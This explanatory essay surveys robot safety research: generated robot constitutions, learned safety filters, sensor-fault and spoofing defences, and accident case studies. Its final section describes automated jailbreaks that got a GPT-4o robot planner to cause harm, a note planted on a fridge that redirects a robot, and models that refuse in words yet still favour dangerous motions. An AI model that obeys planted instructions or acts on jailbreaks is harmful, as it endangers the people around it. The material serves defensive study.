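In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried to produce common-sense limits in bulk. A *robot constitution* is a list of plain-language rules that developers put in the prompt of the model judging or directing a robot's actions. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Roboticists said in 2009 that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English, an obstacle that language models have since removed.

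Sermanet and colleagues generated their rules from pictures:

1. They took an ordinary image from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks.
2. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made it.
3. The vision-language model invented several contexts for the new scene, wrote good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules that would prevent the bad ones. A picture with an added chainsaw produced the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
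4. A program went through the rules one at a time. It added a rule to the constitution only if the existing ones didn't already cover it and it created no ethical conflict with them.

The contexts matter because picking up the chainsaw to cut off a table leg suits a demolition robot but not a robot butler.

Rules written this way still have exceptions, so Sermanet and colleagues also used a language model to amend them. The model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong answer, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats the process. Asimov's first law, for example, might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm. That is more sensible, but it is no longer a limit in the control engineer's sense, because the robot now has something to optimise and has to judge what counts as harm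 and how much there is.

To measure agreement with people, the ASIMOV benchmark presents a situation and an instruction, and a model says whether the instruction violates the constitution. The score is the percentage of answers that match the human labels, of which the evaluation set has 1,140. In a second test, the prompt tells the model that its sense of good and bad is reversed but that it must still follow the constitution. This shows how much work the written rules do when the model's own judgement is no help. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

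| Constitution | Normal | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

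The best average, 84.3%, depends heavily on the second test. Under normal conditions, the longest constitution scored only 2.6 percentage points higher than Asimov's laws and 4.1 points higher than no constitution. The comparison with no constitution is also imperfect, because the model without one was asked a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. The longest constitution is about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel. A two-rule constitution that appeals to the idea of a good person scored slightly higher than the longest one under normal conditions, at 88.8%, but fell to 61.3% with values reversed.

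Both sides can cite these numbers. Detailed rules help most when nobody can trust the model's judgement, which is the situation control engineers worry about. When its judgement is good, a short instruction to use it works about as well as detailed rules.

Some of the remaining errors are only annoying. In a live demonstration, the system objected to somebody cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a constitution cannot work alone, because interpreting it takes common sense. They still want one because people can read and edit it, and because the small, fast models that suit robots may lack the knowledge it contains.

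### Applying a rule to what the camera shows

Jindal and colleagues built a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, which uses text, pictures and video, and tested the leading models of September 2025 on it. Given a written scenario based on hospital injury reports, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. Models also recognised risks less well in video than in text, with an accuracy gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

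In the most informative test, the prompt stated the robot's limits. In one example, the robot can lift 10 kilograms with each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms, and cannot lift more than 20. The model must point to the objects in a picture that the robot can lift. Across 164 such tasks, the models broke the stated limits 38.6% to 75% of the time. The rules were complete, but the models failed because they could not tell from the picture which objects the rules covered.

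A similar gap appears between noticing a danger and acting on it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes AgentSafe, a benchmark of 1,350 hazardous tasks that scores perception, planning and execution separately. Many of the systems tested perceived a hazard but failed to plan around it.

Training narrows these gaps. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, 2025) describes a system in which one model reasons and plans while another moves the robot. The planning model was better than its predecessor at recognising risks, judging the effects of actions and timing interventions. When the team trained it to reason about safety before answering, it got the best results so far on the pointing test.

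Its successor came out in July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new planning model follows safety instructions and detects people better than earlier and rival models. It stops a humanoid robot when someone is nearby and restarts it when the area is clear. A light curtain does the same job in a factory, but here the stop depends on a trained model recognising a person. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Google DeepMind does not rely on such judgements alone. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect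 barrier.

### A filter for spilled sweets

One of the video questions in ASIMOV-2.0 is about the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. In control theory, this is when the system reaches the edge of the safe set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by an average of 0.75 seconds, too large an error for a robot that has to stop a tilting mug from spilling.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, showed how a filter could compute that edge from camera images. Their robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. No practical formula describes how sweets slide around in a soft bag, and the cameras cannot see inside it. The researchers therefore replaced the formulas with trained models:

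1. They recorded 1,300 attempts. In 1,000 the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without a spill, and in 150 it spilled.
2. An existing vision model compressed the camera images into a long list of numbers, the *latent state* z. The researchers trained a second model to predict the next latent state from recent ones and the robot's action. The two together form a *world model*.
3. They labelled by hand the images that showed a spill, and trained a classifier ℓ(z) to give positive scores to safe images and negative scores to spills.
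4. They computed a safety value function by trial and error inside the world model, so the arm did not have to spill any more sweets.
5. At work, the filter predicts the latent state that a proposed action would produce. If its value is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. If not, a fallback policy takes over.

The value function follows the same pattern as the one for collisions:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

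Here u is the robot's action and z′ is the next latent state. The classifier's score replaces the distance to a person, and an average over the world model's predictions replaces the worst case over disturbances. Nakamura and colleagues note that a more cautious version could use the worst of several predictions.

A simulated task shows what the value function adds to the classifier. An arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a collision filter would have been useless. In one run, the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when the red blocks were lying on the table. The value function had turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip and nothing could save them. Over 50 trials, the researchers compared their filter with one that blocks actions whose estimated risk of failure exceeds a threshold:

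| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With risk filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With risk filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The task policy had already trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, and the latent filter reused the policy's world model. The improvement therefore came from the filter looking ahead and overriding the policy. This is evidence for control even when the limit is learned.

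On the real arm, the filter blocked a remote operator's attempt to yank the bag up by its closed end. It only slowed the motion when the operator swung the bag from side to side, and it did not interfere when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

The researchers then tested a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the opening was secretly sealed. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%. Sweets still fell out in about a quarter of the 15 runs, but most of these spills were small. With a well-trained policy, the filter made no difference, and only one Skittle fell in 15 runs.

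### Limits in ordinary language

Labelling spills by hand is slow, and a family will want to set some limits by talking to the robot. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind for a mobile robot. The filter translates safety instructions into constraints on position and movement. It then compares possible motions and replaces the robot's plan with one that keeps a positive safety margin while staying as close as possible to the original path.

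Suppose the woman in the kitchen says, "Keep well away from my daughter when you're carrying something hot." The robot might translate this into the rule "if the held object is hot, stay at least 1 metre from this child." An ordinary filter can then enforce the distance. But a trained model first has to interpret "well away" as 1 metre, classify the mug as hot, and identify which of the two children in the room is her daughter. The filter's guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in those steps.

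Some systems ask a language model to translate safety rules into formal logic, which a program can then check exactly. Taheri and colleagues found that on long tasks the translated rules could be incomplete or wrong, and one such system let a robot leave an oven on with its door open. Their own method keeps the rules in plain language and makes them conditional. For example, "never touch a person while holding a knife" still allows a robot to help somebody out of a chair, which "never touch a person" would forbid.

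In a test on 97 long instructions that mixed harmless and harmful parts, the method completed the harmless parts 83.5% of the time and carried out none of the harmful ones. However, it discards any rule that would make a legitimate part of the task impossible, and it uses a language model to identify which parts are legitimate. A control engineer would object that a limit is supposed to hold even when the model misidentifies them.

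### What safe behaviour cannot reveal

A robot could also learn limits by watching what people avoid. The method, *inverse constraint learning*, starts from a known reward and a set of safe demonstrations. If the demonstrator repeatedly passes up a path that would have earned more reward, the learner infers that something on that path is forbidden.

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue that this method recovers a *backward reachable tube*, which includes more than the forbidden states. They use the example of someone driving through a forest without hitting a tree. The forbidden states are those in which the car touches a tree. But a careful driver also avoids states in which the car is a metre away and moving too fast to stop or swerve. The tube contains both kinds of state, and is everything outside the maximal safe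 set.

The proof has two steps. A driver who never hits a tree can never have entered a state from which hitting one was unavoidable. A driver who avoids all such states also avoids the trees, because the tube, the set of these states, includes the collisions themselves. The best ways to drive are therefore the same under both limits, so no number of safe demonstrations can show which limit the driver had in mind.

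Qadri and colleagues also show which of the two an ideal learner would report. It compares how often the demonstrator visits a state s with how often a learner without any constraint does:

$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{free}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

The two ρ terms are those frequencies. If the unconstrained learner sometimes visits a state that the demonstrator never visits, the score is infinite and the learner marks that state as forbidden. If the demonstrations cover every safe state, the learner marks the whole tube as forbidden.

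This can be an advantage, because the learner has done the look-ahead calculation as well as finding the limit. But the limit is specific to one robot. Suppose the demonstrations use a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared. At 2 metres per second it needs 2 metres to stop, so no safe demonstration shows it moving at that speed 1.5 metres from a person, and the learner marks that state as forbidden. A robot with brakes twice as strong could pass through that state safely, but will avoid it if given the same limit.

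If the demonstrations come from the robot with stronger brakes, the learned limit at that speed is 1 metre. The robot with weaker brakes can use this limit as a failure set if it works out its own stopping distance. If it assumes that every state outside the limit is safe, it will hit people.

Qadri and colleagues simulated an agile vehicle and a sluggish one, and learned limits for each from about 200 demonstrations around the same obstacle. The learned limits were close to each vehicle's own tube, which was larger for the sluggish vehicle. They suggest learning limits from several machines that move differently and keeping only the states that all the learned limits forbid. That should shrink the result towards the real failure set, but they leave it for future work.

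Two further problems matter more in a home. Demonstrations never cover every safe state, so a learner may forbid carrying tea past the dog because nobody demonstrated it. The method also needs the reward in advance, so the robot must already have a good deal of information about what people want before it can learn what is forbidden. If that information leaves out the woman's dislike of the noisy hallway floor, the robot may attribute her detour to a safety limit.

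### When the failure set is a trained classifier

The theorem about safety filters still applies when the failure set comes from a classifier, but it covers only the states that the classifier marks as failures. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that, even with a perfect solution, their filter offers assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. When they trained a simulated car's world model without any right turns, the filter was too cautious because it treated failure as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could prevent it. A gap in the labels can instead make the filter too permissive, because a classifier that has been trained only on spills may not mark a child holding a grape as a failure.

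Wrong scores are worse than random noise because the fallback policy looks for the action with the highest score. If the classifier wrongly rates a dangerous state as very safe, the fallback may steer towards it, just as an optimiser exploits a mistake in its reward. Long delays between an action and the harm it causes are also a problem. Nakamura and colleagues ran the car's world model for only 25 steps (1.25 seconds) at a time to stop its predictions from drifting. Value functions can link such stretches together, but a child may choke on a blueberry minutes after the robot has left the room.

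A builder can add these newer protections without giving up the older guarantee. If the filter for collisions and force is applied last, its guarantee holds even when the learned filter is wrong.

Researchers could learn more about how far learned limits can go by testing them on whole kinds of harm left out of training. For example, they could train a failure classifier on spills, falls and burns, then test it on choking and poisoning. If it caught most of those dangers, the argument that limits cover only what somebody has thought of would be much weaker. Better scores on existing tests will not settle the question, because a benchmark with 1,140 labelled examples can barely distinguish a system that misses one danger in 1,000 from one that misses one in 10,000.

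Another experiment could use the same labels to train the policy and to build a separate filter. If both missed the same dangers, the filter would add little information about what is harmful, but it might still be better than the policy at preventing the harms the labels cover, as it was with the red blocks.

The strongest evidence will come from accidents and near misses once many robots work in homes. Investigators could check whether each harm was in the robot's failure set. If most were, but the robots failed to foresee them, better prediction and sensing would prevent them, and supporters of control are right that the list of failures can be short. If most were missing from the set, the robots needed a better understanding of what people care about.

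## What happens when the sensors are wrong?

A robot always works from an estimate of the state of a room, which its software assembles from camera images, laser ranges, joint readings and a record of its own movements. Value alignment and control both depend on this estimate. When sunlight hid the toddler from the depth camera, neither a sound objective nor a limit based on the same camera could protect her.

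The tea robot loses 10,000 points for hitting a child and one point per second of delay, so it accepts any risk below one in 5,000 to save two seconds. Suppose it could spend those two seconds checking the floor again before it crosses the kitchen. In the glare, its vision software estimates a one in 10,000 chance that a child is in the way, so the robot sets off without checking. If the real chance in that light is one in 100, the robot has accepted an expected loss of 100 points to save two. Teaching it more about what the family wants would not have helped, because only the probability was wrong.

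### Braking for someone who is closer than the sensor says

The effect on a filter is easier to calculate. The robot in the braking example can slow down at a rate a, and its filter keeps the spare distance h = d − v²/(2a) from becoming negative. If the range sensor reads e metres too far, the filter works with d + e instead of d, and it permits any speed for which d + e − v²/(2a) is at least zero. When the robot reaches the person, d is zero, so its speed can be as high as

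$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2ae}$$

If a robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared and its sensor overestimates the distance to a person by half a metre, the robot hits the person at 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace. The filter brakes as designed, but on a course that would bring the robot to a smooth stop half a metre beyond the person.

Stronger brakes make the collision worse, because the filter starts to slow the robot later. With brakes half as strong, the same sensor error allows an impact at only 1 metre per second.

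The simplest repair is to subtract an error bound ε from every reading. If readings are never more than ε too high, the person is at least as far away as the corrected reading, and the guarantee holds again. But if the engineers allow for 0.5 metres and the error is 0.7, the extra 0.2 metres permit an impact at 0.9 metres per second. Impact speed grows with the square root of the uncovered error, so even 5 centimetres permit 0.45 metres per second. When the sensor is accurate, the same allowance makes the robot stop half a metre short, which makes it awkward to hand someone a mug.

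### Margins for known errors

An error in the robot's measured speed is harder to correct, because its effect depends on what the robot is doing. If the robot travels at 2 metres per second but the sensor reads 1.8, the filter allows 0.81 metres for stopping instead of 1 metre. The filter also miscalculates the effect of braking on h, which is proportional to speed.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derived a margin that accounts for both effects. They evaluate the barrier condition at the estimated state x̂ and subtract the most that an error of size ε could change it:

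$$\dot h(\hat x,u) - \epsilon\,\big(L_1 + L_2 + L_3\lVert u\rVert\big) \ge -\alpha h(\hat x)$$

L₁ limits how quickly the part of ḣ that does not depend on the action u can change between states. L₂ does the same for αh, and L₃ for the factor that multiplies u. If the true error never exceeds ε, an action that passes this test also satisfies the ordinary condition at the true state.

The ordinary filter in the braking example lets the robot hold its speed at an estimated 3 metres and 2 metres per second. Suppose the combined error in distance and speed is at most 0.1. For speeds up to 2 metres per second, the three constants are 1, 1.4 and 0.5, so the robot must already be braking at about 0.25 metres per second squared.

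The margin can also leave the robot with no permitted action. If the robot is standing still an estimated 20 centimetres from the person, h is 0.2, but the margin subtracts at least 0.24. No action satisfies the condition, even though standing still is harmless. An ordinary barrier function therefore does not always have a measurement-robust version, and finding one gets harder as the error grows. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds the condition around a backup controller, so that a safe action exists within the motors' limits. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee. Its filter keeps the robot in the original safe set when errors are small, and in a somewhat larger set when they are not.

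Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway that had to stay close to upright. When they shifted its tilt reading by a constant amount, the ordinary filter let it lean too far and the robust one did not. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 images estimated the tilt from a camera. The largest error in the robust filter's run of the camera test was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 it allowed for, but the Segway stayed safe. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues later used the approach on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

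All of this requires knowing ε. Dean and colleagues point out that machine-learning research mostly studies average error, whereas a filter needs a bound that holds in every state. They propose collecting training images more densely where the safety condition leaves the least room for error. That works for states the engineers can visit in advance, but glare that is missing from the training images can produce an error of any size.

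### Which way round the obstacle?

A filter can also look for one action that is safe in every state the robot might be in, instead of tightening the condition at a single estimate. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared the two designs. Filters that tightened the condition at the estimate tended to allow collisions as errors grew, while those that covered every possible state tended to dither. For example, if a robot cannot tell whether it is slightly to the left or right of a post, neither swerve works in both cases.

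Rober and colleagues therefore split the condition. Their filter assumes the worst about the part that the robot's action does not affect, but trusts the estimate when it chooses which way to steer. They then trained a neural network to reproduce the resulting margin, and trained it further in simulation to shrink the margin where the robot had room to spare. These are some of the results from 1,000 simulated drone flights per filter, at two levels of error:

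| Filter | Unsafe flights, error level 0.1 | Unsafe flights, error level 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Adaptive margin at the estimate | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| Safe in every possible state | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Split condition | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Split condition, learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The filter that covered every possible state also ran out of time before reaching the goal on 2% to 3% of flights.

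On a real robot dog, the ordinary filter avoided two obstacles in seven runs out of ten, and the learned one in all ten. Ten clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of one in four, so the simulations are better evidence. The researchers also knew the errors in the dog's position estimate. Earlier runs had shown that it underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%, and they had added a sideways error of 15 centimetres themselves. They set the filter's error bound to cover both. Even when the bound covers the errors, the learned margin has no formal guarantee, whereas the split condition has a check that can confirm an action is safe after the filter has chosen it.

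### When a sensor can read anything

When an attacker controls a satellite-navigation receiver, or a camera has a smeared lens, there is no useful bound on the sensor's error. In *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024) describe a method that doesn't need one. Engineers list the sets of sensors that might be faulty, and for each set the robot runs a separate estimator that ignores the sensors in that set. Whichever set is faulty, one estimator uses only good readings. Because that could be any of the estimators, the robot looks for an action that is safe under all of their estimates.

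Suppose the tea robot measures its distance to a person with a camera, a laser and an ultrasonic sensor, and any one of them might be faulty. The person is 2 metres away. The laser and the ultrasonic sensor both read 2 metres, but the camera reads 3. Three estimators each ignore a different sensor and average the other two readings. The one that ignores the camera gives 2 metres, and the others give 2.5. If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, the filter from the braking example requires it to brake at 1 metre per second squared for the 2-metre estimate and at 0.5 for the 2.5-metre estimates, so braking at 1 is safe under all three estimates.

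On a straight path, the most cautious estimate settles the matter. But if one estimate places the person to the left and another to the right, there may be no action that suits both, and the robot has to discard an estimate. To decide which, it runs a further estimator for every pair of suspected sets, ignoring the sensors in both. Write x̂ᵢ for the estimate that ignores set i, x̂ⱼ for the one that ignores set j, and x̂ᵢⱼ for the one that ignores both. If x̂ᵢ and x̂ⱼ differ by at least a threshold τ, the rule is

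$$\text{discard } \hat x_i \;\text{ if }\; \lVert \hat x_i - \hat x_{ij}\rVert \ge \tfrac{\tau}{2}, \qquad \text{discard } \hat x_j \;\text{ if }\; \lVert \hat x_j - \hat x_{ij}\rVert \ge \tfrac{\tau}{2}$$

At least one of them must be that far from x̂ᵢⱼ, since otherwise they could not be τ apart. If set i is the bad one, x̂ᵢ and x̂ᵢⱼ both use only good readings, so they stay close together and the robot keeps x̂ᵢ. If conflicts remain after these comparisons, the robot drops the estimates that fit their own sensors' readings worst.

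The robot must be able to work out its state after losing any two suspected sets, because an estimator that decides between two others cannot use the sensors that either of them ignores. In the example, the estimate that ignores the camera disagrees with the one that ignores the laser. The ultrasonic sensor reads 2 metres, so the robot keeps the estimate of 2 metres and rejects the estimate of 2.5. A robot with only a camera and a laser could tell that one of them was wrong, but not which one. The number of estimators also grows quickly, from three for two suspected sets to 55 for ten.

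The method passed both of its simulated tests, but Zhang and colleagues give no success rates, and they chose faults that favored the method. In one test, an attacker falsified a single position reading while a mobile robot passed a pedestrian on a road. In the other, a fault shifted one position reading by about one unit while a spacecraft had to stay between 0.25 and 1.5 units from a satellite. The mobile robot had two readings of each position coordinate, and only one of each was treated as suspect, so it always had a good reading of both coordinates. If two whole receivers had been suspect, removing both would have left the robot with a heading but no position.

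### Living with more than one possible state

*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) explains what a robot can do with less redundancy. Suppose an attacker controls at most s sensors. If the robot can work out its state after losing any 2s sensors, it can identify the true state by finding a group of all but s sensors whose readings are consistent with one another. The attacker controls at most s members of that group, so the honest members are enough to determine the state, and the others can agree with them only by reporting that state correctly. If the robot can tolerate losing only s sensors, it gets a short list of candidate states that includes the true one. It can still stay safe if some action is safe for every state on the list.

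In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested a related filter on a real quadrotor. They set the drone to stay inside a square 6 metres across and then falsified one of its position readings. With an ordinary filter, the drone left the square when they froze the reading at 2.5 metres, shrank it to a quarter of its true value or shifted it by 1.5 metres. When the reading is quartered, for example, a drone 4 metres from the centre appears to be only 1 metre away, with plenty of room. With the secure filter switched on, the drone came back inside and resumed its route. If the filter finds no action that suits every candidate state, it commands the drone to hover.

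The two sets of readings in this test were copies of a single signal, and the researchers corrupted one copy. The test showed that the filter can cope with a false copy, but the researchers leave tests with two independent sensors, each with its own errors, for later work.

A robot can also check one kind of sensor against another. In *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) had a simulated delivery drone compare each estimate of its position with a laser scan. The drone used a stored map to work out what the scan should look like at each estimated position, and rejected estimates that did not match. An attacker could falsify the scan as well, but only across about 8 degrees, so the drone could find that sector and ignore it. This method assumes that the surroundings match the map, which is more likely in a city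 of fixed buildings than in a kitchen. A crawling toddler would not be on the map and is roughly 40 centimetres wide, which is about 8 degrees of the scan at 3 metres, so a robot using this method could ignore the toddler as false data.

### The 737 MAX and the Cruise robotaxi

Two well-documented accidents show what a protective function can do when its picture of the world is false.

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flying as Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by itself to prevent stalls. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that MCAS had relied on a single sensor for the angle at which the wings met the air, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The sensor gave false readings,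 and MCAS forced the nose down. Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down another 737 MAX in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the committee listed nine factors contributing to the Lion Air crash, and DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) mentions mechanical problems and poor pilot training as well as design.

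A kitchen robot that brakes for a person who isn't there causes a short delay, but MCAS created danger by responding to a stall that wasn't happening. An error margin would have made this worse by making MCAS step in sooner. With a second sensor, MCAS could have detected that the readings disagreed and left the flying to the pilots. Arkansas Online (2019) reported that Boeing's changes after the crash included how these sensors send information to the cockpit.

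*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the Cruise accident from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by engineering consultants. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her at about 30 kilometres per hour, ran over her and stopped. Although its sensors were working, it had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after one. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it moved off again and dragged her for 6 metres.

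Pulling over was the car's fallback policy, and it would have been sensible after a side impact. The consultants found no hardware or software failure. One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Her body was also holding the car back, which made a front wheel spin. The car treated this as a fault and stopped. Otherwise, it might have gone on for 30 metres. The car therefore had sensor data that contradicted its classification of the collision, but the software used that data late and without interpreting it correctly.

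Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission to move. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, records that Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because it could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was.

### Asking for help

Waiting for a person is a good response to doubt if the robot can tell when it is in doubt. Its confidence therefore has to be *calibrated*, meaning that when it is 90% sure, it is right about nine times in ten.

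*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. In 2023, Ren, Dixit and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. The language model proposes several next steps and scores each one. If only one step passes a calibrated cut-off, the robot takes it, but if several pass, the robot asks a person to choose.

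To set the cut-off, the builder collects n situations with known right answers and records how far the model's score f for the right answer fell short of 1. The cut-off q̂ is the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest of these shortfalls, where δ is the share of misses the builder will tolerate. In a new situation x, the robot keeps the set

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - f(y \mid x) \le \hat q\,\}, \qquad P\big(y^* \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

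where y* is the right answer. Suppose the builder tests the tea robot's vision on 99 pictures of things on kitchen floors and tolerates 10% misses. If the 90th smallest shortfall is 0.7, the robot keeps every label that scores at least 0.3. On a clear day the vision model gives "toy" a score of 0.95, and the robot drives round the toy. In glare it gives "toy" 0.55, "child" 0.35 and "shadow" 0.1. Two labels survive, so the robot stops and asks.

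The method works without knowing how the model produces its scores. Sinha and colleagues see this as a reason to invest in the method, because running several copies of a large model to see whether they agree takes too much computing power, and outsiders can rarely inspect the model's training data.

Conformal prediction can also supply the error bound that a filter needs. If the 90th smallest of 99 test errors in a range sensor is 0.3 metres, the next error has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than that. This guarantee is far too weak for a moving robot. A bound that fails at most once in 10,000 readings needs at least 9,999 test readings, and if a robot takes 20 readings a second, its sensor error could still exceed the bound about every eight minutes. A builder can instead calibrate on the largest error in each trip, but must then record thousands of trips.

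The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same mix as the test situations, and it holds only on average over that mix. A robot that is right about 90% of floors could be right about nearly all the toys but only half the children. Sinha and colleagues ask what it would mean for a situation to be unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet. They also want robots to separate the doubts that matter for a task from those that don't, since a robot that keeps asking tires the people who answer. A reply also takes seconds, so asking works only where the robot can wait safely.

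The hardest case for this method is a confident mistake. When glare makes an empty floor look certain, only one answer survives the cut-off, and the robot has no reason to ask. The three kinds of protection therefore cover different faults:

| Fault | Error margin | Several estimators | Asking when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small offset or slow drift | Covered up to the bound | Covered if the drifting sensor is in a suspected set | Usually missed, because readings look normal |
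| One sensor reads anything at all | Missed | Covered if enough other sensors remain | Covered only if the conflict lowers confidence |
| Glare or fog affects every sensor | Covered only if the bound allows for it | Missed | Covered if confidence falls |
| Sensors work but software misreads the scene | Missed | Covered only if another estimate interprets the scene independently | Covered if the software recognises the ambiguity |
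| No sensor can detect the danger | Missed | Missed | Missed |

For dangers that no sensor can detect, Sinha and colleagues recommend giving robots touch, hearing and smell as well as sight, and building them from soft materials to reduce the harm when control fails. If a robot misjudges a distance and runs into someone at 1.4 metres per second, a light, padded one will hurt that person less than a heavy metal one.

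## What happens when someone tries to misdirect the robot?

People can mislead a robot even when all its sensors work. A robot that runs on a language model acts on spoken requests, printed signs and earlier conversations as well as measured distances and speeds, so anyone who supplies some of those words may be able to influence what it does.

Someone might order a tea robot to do harm, as when a visitor tells it to pour tea over a toddler. They might plant a false instruction in its surroundings, as when a neighbour sticks a note on the fridge saying that all tea now goes to the flat next door. Or they might use false alarms to keep it from doing its job, as when a teenager shouts "Fire!" every time it picks up a mug.

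*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the first part of the system that the attacker compromises, so the note on the fridge is a different problem from a dazzled camera. The camera captures the note correctly, but the model then treats the words as an order. Error margins and spare sensors don't help, because every camera would capture the same note.

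### Why refusal is weak protection for a robot

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and this works quite well when people ask plainly. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, tested a planner for a wheeled robot that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it to cause seven kinds of harm, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. Plain requests succeeded 1.3% of the time. An automated attack designed to defeat the planner's training succeeded 92.3% of the time.

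The planner reads a request to judge whether it is harmful, so whoever writes the request can influence that judgement as well as the task. Robots that learn their goals from people pushing their arms have a similar weakness, because a visitor with other aims can push the arm and teach the robot the wrong goal.

A request can also be dangerous even when its wording is harmless. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, give the example of "move forward", which is catastrophic near a cliff or a person. A model that learned to refuse from text has learned to recognise harmful sentences, so it may not refuse this one.

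Even a refusal may not stop the robot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes models that decline a request in words while still giving a high probability to the dangerous movement, so training a model to refuse does not guarantee that the arm stays still. Better training also cannot prevent someone from tampering with the model's commands. Huang and colleagues point out that if the model runs on a distant server, an attacker who gets into the connection can change a command after the model has made a safe decision.

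### RoboGuard: rules for the scene, then a check on the plan

Ravichandran and colleagues respond by giving the judgement to a separate model that never reads the request. Before their system, RoboGuard, starts work, a designer gives it a list of the robot's functions and some general rules. In the experiments there were three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. While the robot is working, RoboGuard goes through these steps:

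1. It receives the robot's map of its surroundings. The map lists places the robot can drive to and objects it has seen, with links that show which places connect and which objects the robot can reach from where.
2. An isolated language model, which the researchers call the *root of trust*, reads the rules, the functions and the map. It works out step by step what each rule means in this scene, and writes the result in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must happen or never happen over time.
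3. RoboGuard joins these statements into one specification, which requires all of them to hold:

$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$$

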